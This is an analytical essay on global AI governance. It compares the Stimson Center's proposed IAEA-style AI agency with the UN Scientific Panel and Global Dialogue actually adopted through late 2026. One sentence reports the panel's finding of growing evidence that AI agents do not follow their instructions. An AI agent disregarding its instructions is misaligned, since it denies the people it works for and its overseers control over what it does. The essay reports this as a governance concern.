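The agency would mostly monitor and advise. The description of its task includes the word "regulating" once, but only the third of its five functions involves any oversight. The chapter also calls for audits to be built into the framework, and for AI systems that break human rights law to be banned, or at least suspended until safeguards are in place. It does not specify who would carry out the audits or impose the bans.

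If a company skipped the safety tests that the framework requires and released a model that helps amateurs make a nerve agent, the agency could publish a report saying so. It would have no stated right to see the company's test records, enter its data centre or order the model's withdrawal, so any inspection or forced withdrawal would depend on the company's home government. The IAEA, by contrast, sends inspectors into nuclear plants under agreements with each country, and its board can refer a violator to the Security Council.

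The authors acknowledged that the IAEA precedent fits AI badly. Nuclear material gives off radiation, and the IAEA can put cameras and sensors in the buildings that hold it. If a country blocks them, the agency usually finds out. AI has no such physical marker. There is also less agreement on what it would mean to prevent AI's proliferation, and even a system's developers may not understand how it reaches its answers. The authors still called the IAEA their model, though they mainly took from it the idea of a permanent agency with a staff and some standing. They thought a small UN office, which Guterres had suggested, might lack the "agility, capacity, and coordination authority" for the job.

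A body that only reports can still be useful. If it publicly finds that a company has skipped its tests, journalists, investors and other governments can act on that finding, which small countries can't produce themselves. That is a good case for a monitoring body, though a more modest one than the comparison with the IAEA implies.

### The campaign before the summit

The programme promoted its proposed agency ahead of the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024. On 11 November 2023 it held a one-hour roundtable at the Paris Peace Forum with its Qatari partners. The speakers included María Fernanda Espinosa, a former president of the General Assembly, and Chris Sharrock, Microsoft's vice president for UN affairs, according to *Prospects for Global Governance to Harness AI for Humanity*, by Ponzio, Yusuf and Al Baker. Further roundtables followed in Doha that December and in Nairobi in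 May 2024. The Nairobi conference produced a coalition of civil society groups on AI, whose members took part in consultations on a UN scientific panel.

The proposal reached its widest audience through Project Syndicate, which supplies commentary to newspapers. On 26 March 2024, it published *A breakthrough opportunity for global governance*, by Mubarak Al Kuwari, Ponzio and Sultan Barakat. Al Kuwari directs the Doha Forum, and Barakat then directed the Global Institute for Strategic Research. The article described the agency in a few sentences and gave about as much space to the Peacebuilding Council. The three writers expected resistance from governments, but took hope from the declaration countries had adopted at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

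Their article does not mention the IAEA. It also says the agency would monitor companies under an "agreed" framework, where the 2023 text had "emerging". This small change makes clear that the agency would have no rules to monitor companies against until governments had settled them.

The programme revised the proposal again in the Stimson Center's *Future of International Cooperation Report 2024*, by Ponzio, Yusuf, Natika Kantaria and Henrietta Skareng.

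| | September 2023 | March 2024 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | To the General Assembly and Security Council | The same | Also on initiatives of the World Trade Organization and G20 |
| Monitoring | Industry safeguards, under an emerging framework | Industry safeguards, under an agreed framework | Industry safeguards and computing power, with a register of AI chips |
| Development | Coordinates countries and regional bodies | Not listed | Also coordinates the World Trade Organization and G20 |
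| Scientific panel | Supports the agency | Supports the agency | Becomes a subsidiary body of the agency |

The chip register is the best addition. Developers train the most powerful models on large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies make. If those companies had to report their sales, the agency would know roughly who could train such a model, even without a radiation signature to detect. The register wouldn't show what the chips were used for, and it would miss smuggled chips. If it covered only the largest buyers, it would also become less useful as developers learned to do more with fewer chips.

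The 2024 version also has a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership with companies to widen access to advanced AI or pay for new work on it. It is modelled on Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. The agency would both oversee this partnership and monitor the companies in it, so it might hesitate to criticise companies whose help it needs.

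### The case for using existing UN bodies

Ryan Nabil, of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation in Washington, published the opposite argument in the same month as the original proposal. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* (Nabil, 2023) responds to Guterres, OpenAI's Sam Altman and others, not to Stimson, but most of its points also apply to Stimson's proposed agency.

Nuclear power depends on reactors, fissile material and secret knowledge, while the data, algorithms and skills for AI are much easier to get. Private companies dominate AI, whereas governments dominate the nuclear industry, so an agency designed to monitor governments would miss the main developers of AI. The great powers also broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is bad, but experts still dispute whether AI's long-term dangers are real. Even on autonomous weapons, a fairly well-defined subject, five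 countries including India and Russia voted against a non-binding UN resolution in autumn 2023, and eight more, including China, abstained.

Nabil concluded that weapons, surveillance and economic development need different rules from different institutions, and that the UN should find the areas where it has an advantage and work through its existing agencies. The International Telecommunication Union, for example, could do more on technical standards, and other agencies could help poor countries assess risks. Most of this would be voluntary and would avoid military questions. Nabil accepted that new institutions might become necessary in the long run.

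The point about easy access is the least convincing, because Nabil also writes that advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of countries and companies. The two claims can both be true, since many people can use or adapt a model that very few could have built, but a chip register is aimed at the few who can build one. The point about consensus is much harder to answer, because the programme's reports discuss at length why countries ought to agree but say little about why the United States or China would let a UN agency examine their leading companies. Nabil's warning against a broad agency without a specific mandate also fits the proposed agency rather well, as its remit ranges from Security Council resolutions to development aid.

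Both sides list advising governments, sharing good practice and helping poor countries. They differ on monitoring and on whether the work needs a new organisation.

### The prediction of many overlapping bodies

Klein and Patrick (2024), at the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, published *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* five days before the Project Syndicate article. They thought the search for a single institution had already faded, and expected a "regime complex", a collection of overlapping institutions with none in charge. Climate policy works like this, with a UN convention, a separate treaty on the ozone layer, the IPCC, several funds, the development banks and clubs of countries and cities.

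Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick saw three advantages for AI. Different bodies can work at the same time on science, standards, access and security. Membership can vary, so a small group of countries with advanced AI can move quickly on one problem while the whole UN discusses another. Countries can also begin with voluntary principles without spending years on a treaty.

They were equally clear about the drawbacks, and cited cyberspace as a warning. Without coordination, institutions duplicate one another's work and leave gaps between them. Countries that dislike the rules in one forum can turn to another or set up a rival.

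This forecast held up well over the next six months. By September 2024 governments had the G7's Hiroshima process, a declaration from a second AI summit in Seoul, a growing number of national AI safety institutes and the UN's own negotiations. The Stimson Center's 2024 report lists most of these. It also contains what amounts to the programme's reply, that scattered obligations encourage companies and countries to go "forum shopping" and leave nobody accountable. The agency would provide the missing coordination.

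That identifies a real problem, but a coordinator needs some power over the bodies it coordinates, and the G7 is not obliged to take direction from a UN agency. The proposal works better if the agency is one more member of the regime complex, tracking the others and bringing in countries that the smaller clubs leave out.

### The UN's own advisers

Guterres had meanwhile appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, with 39 experts from governments, companies and universities. In its interim report of December 2023, the body already assumed that there would be more than one institution, as Klein and Patrick noted. Its subsequent consultations involved more than 2,000 participants, 250 written submissions and over 100 online discussions, according to its co-chairs, Artigas and Manyika (2024).

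The final report, in September 2024, made seven recommendations:

- an international scientific panel on AI
- a regular policy dialogue between governments
- an exchange for technical standards
- a network to train people in countries with little AI expertise
- a global fund for AI
- a framework for governing data
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

The advisory body considered an international AI agency and decided not to recommend one yet. It thought governments might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if AI's risks became more serious and more concentrated.

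This was awkward for Ponzio, Al Kuwari and Barakat, who had written in March that the agency's design should reflect the body's recommendations. The body's experts had chosen a small office of the kind that the 2023 report described as too weak. They would also have created an agency only if the risks were grave enough to justify enforcement, a higher threshold than Stimson's. Such an agency would have had more power than the one Stimson proposed.

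The programme's proposal for a scientific panel fared better. In 2023 it suggested that the advisory body design the panel, and a year later both the body and the draft Global Digital Compact called for one. On this evidence, the programme deserves little credit for that, because several other groups had proposed an IPCC for AI, and the 2023 report built on earlier work by the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society group.

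The programme's 2024 report, written while the compact was still a draft, supported the panel. Ponzio and his co-authors wanted the panel to work under their proposed agency, arguing that scientific advice has little effect unless a policy body is ready to use it. They suggested that governments discuss this arrangement in the global dialogue on AI that the draft also proposed. But the draft did not include the agency, and world leaders were due to adopt the compact in New York that month.

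## What the UN adopted and how Stimson responded, September 2024 to December 2026

World leaders adopted the Pact for the Future on 22 September 2024, with the Global Digital Compact annexed to it. In the compact, they promised to create two UN bodies on AI, a scientific panel and a global dialogue, but not an agency. Governments took eleven months to agree on how the two would work, and almost six more to appoint the panel's members. The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, five days before the dialogue first met.

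### The Global Digital Compact

The compact is a political agreement, not a treaty, and AI is only one of its subjects. The United Nations says the panel is meant to give international talks on AI the best available evidence. Governments also called on existing standards organisations to work together on AI. They asked the Secretary-General for ways to fund AI skills and equipment in poorer countries through voluntary contributions.

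Most of this came from the Secretary-General's advisory body, which had published its report a few days earlier. The American Enterprise Institute's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) traces the panel and the dialogue to that report, and the advisory body to a 2020 UN roadmap.

In January 2025 the UN also turned the office of its technology envoy into the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates digital policy across the UN system. Ponzio's programme had feared that this kind of small office would be too weak.

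### The resolution of August 2025

Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the details, and the UN General Assembly adopted the resulting *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* by consensus on 26 August 2025.

The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They review existing research and publish one report a year, plus shorter briefs when they see a need. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the members can tell governments that safeguards are failing, for example, but can't recommend a specific law.

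Supporters and critics both call the panel an "IPCC for AI", but governments approve the IPCC's climate summaries line by line. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a similar check, an advisory council that could change the report's wording by a two-thirds vote. The General Assembly gave nobody that power, which leaves the scientists freer. But no government has formally endorsed their findings, which makes the findings easier to ignore.

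Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described this tension in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published in June 2026. He wrote that governments need assessments that take account of politics, that scientists need freedom from political influence, and that institutions lose their authority when they fail to balance the two.

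The Global Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside an existing UN event. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss subjects such as safety, human rights, open-source models and the compatibility of national rules, but they do not negotiate a text. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, then write a summary.

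The second year differs slightly because the co-chairs for 2027 must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI, which will feed into a review of the compact. At that review, in the session opening in September 2027, the General Assembly can also decide whether the two bodies continue in their present form.

The Secretariat supports both bodies from existing resources, with no new money from the UN's regular budget. The General Assembly encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute, on condition that the contributions are public. Chatham House, the London think tank, reported concern at the time that money from technology firms could compromise the bodies' independence. In July 2026, the panel's secretariat thanked four donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. None of them is an AI company, so the problem has not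 arisen yet, but four donors are few for a body meant to serve 193 countries.

Governments also barred both bodies from discussing military AI. The panel has read this broadly, leaving out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technology. Much of Stimson's research therefore falls outside the new system. The boundary is also hard to draw, as the MegaSyn experiment with drug-design software showed.

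### The launch and the Security Council debate

The Global Dialogue formally began in New York in September 2025, during the week when world leaders address the General Assembly. At the launch, Guterres described a system with three pillars: policy (the dialogue), science (the panel) and capacity.

On 24 September the Security Council held its own debate on AI, chaired by South Korea's president. The Stimson Center covered it in *AI on the Agenda* (2025), its main commentary on the UN's AI work that autumn. Many countries raised the military questions that the General Assembly had just excluded from the new bodies. Others discussed disinformation, cyberattacks, health systems or peacekeeping logistics. The commentary's main criticism is that the Council needs to decide which parts of AI are its responsibility.

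The Council's members disagreed about whether it had any role. Russia thought work there would duplicate talks elsewhere. The United States rejected "efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". Its tone had been quite different less than a year earlier, when it hosted a Council debate on the subject under the previous administration.

Stimson's commentary favours small steps, either Slovenia's proposal for regular briefings to the Council on how AI affects peace and security, or Guyana's proposal to use AI to monitor whether countries carry out the Council's resolutions. It does not mention an AI agency. It also quotes Giulia Neaher, who said at a briefing before the debate that governments must consider how AI's uses differ between regions, particularly those with little say in international institutions. The fellowship she works on has the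 same theme.

### The appointment of the panel

The General Assembly appointed the AI panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026, by 117 votes to 2. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the United States demanded the vote, and only Paraguay joined it in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert, citing the expert's links to a state-owned bank. The Associated Press reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

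The American representative called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said that the UN should not "regulate or stifle" technologies on which economic and strategic competition depends. This is wrong as a description of the panel, which can't regulate anything. It makes more sense as a warning about where such bodies might lead, and that warning applies much more strongly to the agency Stimson proposed.

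Two Americans nevertheless sit on the panel, the most the rules allow any country. China and Germany also have two each. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist, as co-chairs.

### The first report

The panel first met in March 2026 and had about three months to write the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel's members broadly agreed with the findings, though none had to endorse every point.

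The panel's central warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. Policymakers face what the panel calls an evidence dilemma, because they have too little evidence to act on now but waiting for more may leave them acting too late. The panel counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company pledges, and found that people rarely measure whether they work. It also found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence of cases where they don't.

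The panel also reported that the United States has an estimated 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. It said that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models, and that the institutions that could assess them independently "remain embryonic".

This finding is probably the best support Ponzio's proposal has received from the UN, although the panel did not mention the proposal in making it. If most governments can't examine the models they depend on, there is a case for a body that does so on their behalf. The panel is not allowed to recommend one, and went no further than calling a UN platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between governments, scientists and AI developers.

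Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that the report defines AI without reference to the people who design and train it, and feared that other policymakers would copy the definition. He acknowledged that the panel elsewhere blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions. His objection to the definition is fair, and policymakers do copy definitions from one another. But the report as a whole makes clear who builds AI, because it repeatedly discusses the few companies and countries that control it.

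### The first Global Dialogue

The dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside the AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. It was a success by that measure, since few other AI meetings include so many governments.

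One of the two co-chairs, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, had hoped for much more. In the ITU announcement of the event he said that it should "spark AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the conference that founded the UN in 1945. The co-chairs' summary is more subdued. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build real capacity, not just access.
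- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide who benefits, and closing them takes sustained investment.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring everyone together.

These are weak because it is hard to imagine a delegation objecting to any of them. They contain no deadline, no sum of money and no promise by any company. However, the resolution had asked only for a summary, so the weakness lies in the design rather than in how the co-chairs ran the meeting.

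Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, saw value in the meeting itself as other opportunities for cooperation shrank. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* covered the dialogue as one of several competing AI meetings that season, much as Klein and Patrick had predicted.

The second dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as the co-chairs, appointed in October 2026. They will run the consultations on common understandings.

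### The proposal and the outcome compared

| Function | The agency Stimson proposed, 2023–2024 | What the UN adopted, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | A panel of scientists and industry experts, placed under the agency in the 2024 version | A panel of 40 experts that reports every year and answers to no agency |
| Standards | Coordinates existing initiatives and spreads good practice | Leaves standards to existing organisations; the dialogue discusses how to make national rules compatible |
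| Monitoring | Reports on companies' safeguards and computing power, and keeps a register of AI chips | None |
| Enforcement | None beyond publishing its findings | None |
| Help for poorer countries | Coordinates work on AI for development, with a partnership to widen access | Discussion of the gaps, and voluntary contributions |

What the UN adopted is closest to Stimson's proposal on science. The UN's panel includes people from the private sector, as Stimson's would have, and relies on disclosure to deal with their conflicts of interest. Neither includes enforcement. They differ mainly on monitoring. The UN's panel can summarise a published study of a company's safety tests, but it has no mandate to check whether the company ran them.

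A match is not evidence of influence, though. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the panel the direct product of a recommendation by the Secretary-General's advisory body. Oxford's plan for a panel also described how one would work in far more detail than Stimson's. It recommended publishing the annual report in time for the dialogue, as the UN does. Even that proves little, since anyone designing the panel and the dialogue together might have thought of it.

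The ideas more particular to Stimson are a better test, and the UN adopted none of them. They were the agency with its chip register, the placement of the panel under that agency, and a partnership with companies that was modelled on vaccine funds.

The programme also had access outside its Nairobi coalition. In July 2025, while governments were still negotiating the resolution, Stimson helped convene an informal roundtable of ambassadors. Seventeen diplomatic missions co-sponsored it, including that of Costa Rica, which was leading the AI negotiations with Spain. But the roundtable was about carrying out the Pact for the Future as a whole, and access to negotiators doesn't show that Stimson shaped any clause on AI.

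### Ponzio's reports of 2025 and 2026

After the summit, AI became a smaller part of the programme's public agenda. The Stimson Center's *Global Governance Innovation Report 2025* was mainly about the environment. The Center's joint report with the Doha Forum in autumn 2025 focused on justice, according to IISD's *Stimson International Cooperation Report Spotlights Justice in Action*.

*Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (Ponzio, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), the next annual report, is about peace and security. Qatar, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund and the Global Challenges Foundation helped pay for it. The report tracks how well governments are keeping the promises they made in the Pact for the Future, and so far covers 452 indicators. More than half show at least some progress, though that is a low bar.

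The summary on the web page for the Stimson Center's *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (2026) includes AI among ten "flagship commitments" that Ponzio and his co-authors think the world could remember as achievements of the 2024 summit. They place the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue under one of the ten, science and technology for human rights. The page has recommendations on the Security Council, peacekeeping and climate warnings, but none for an AI agency.

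The programme seems to have moved from asking for a stronger institution to defending the weaker ones that exist. That would be sensible, because governments that are cutting the budgets of old agencies are unlikely to pay for a new one. The report describes an "extreme liquidity crisis" at the UN and a 23 per cent fall in development aid from 2024 to 2025. The drawback is that nobody at Stimson is pressing very visibly for monitoring, the one function in its proposal that the UN still lacks.

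Ponzio has also taken an interest in who will succeed Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December 2026. The report calls on the UN to choose a peacemaker who would make full use of mediation. AI isn't part of that advice, although the next Secretary-General will recommend the panel's next members and be in office for the compact's review.

### How much can the new bodies do?

Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) called the new system a "symbolic triumph" that would be "mostly powerless" in practice. It cited a shortage of money, the rivalry between the United States and China, and the lack of any means of enforcement. It added that the two bodies could still set agendas and produce norms, which can matter even when they aren't binding.

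The first part of this judgement has held up. The American vote in February bore out the worry about politics, and neither body has gained any power since. The second part is harder to assess after one report and one meeting, because norms take years to form. Governments will not have to agree on anything until the consultations before May 2027.

New York University's Center on International Cooperation wanted the dialogue to aim higher. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, proposed that governments use the first two sessions to prepare a "Global AI Governance Roadmap", one framework with six annexes. The annexes would cover:

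- a common way to test the most advanced models, with thresholds for disclosure
- a declaration on AI and reliable information
- access to computing power, data and skills
- guidelines for governments' own use of AI
- a mechanism to make national rules compatible
- a paper on options for coordinating the many institutions

The first annex would supply some of the rules that Stimson's proposed agency lacked. The last annex would let governments choose between a council, a committee of UN agencies and an observatory. The observatory is closest to what Ponzio had in mind, and it would be easier to persuade governments to accept it than an agency named after the nuclear inspectorate.

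Camelli and de Mooij want governments to negotiate these texts, but they describe the dialogue as a "non-negotiating format". They warned that the first session must not shrink to two days of scripted national statements. The session's summary contains none of the six annexes. The present rules offer at most the common understandings of 2027, and a government that calls the whole exercise an overreach can refuse to accept them. This matters more for AI than for most subjects because that government has most of the computing power.

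On 23 November 2026, Guterres nevertheless called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported that month in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Governments had left oversight out of the 2025 resolution. His deadline falls six months after the New York dialogue and during the session in which the General Assembly is due to review the compact. He will have been out of office for almost eleven months by then.
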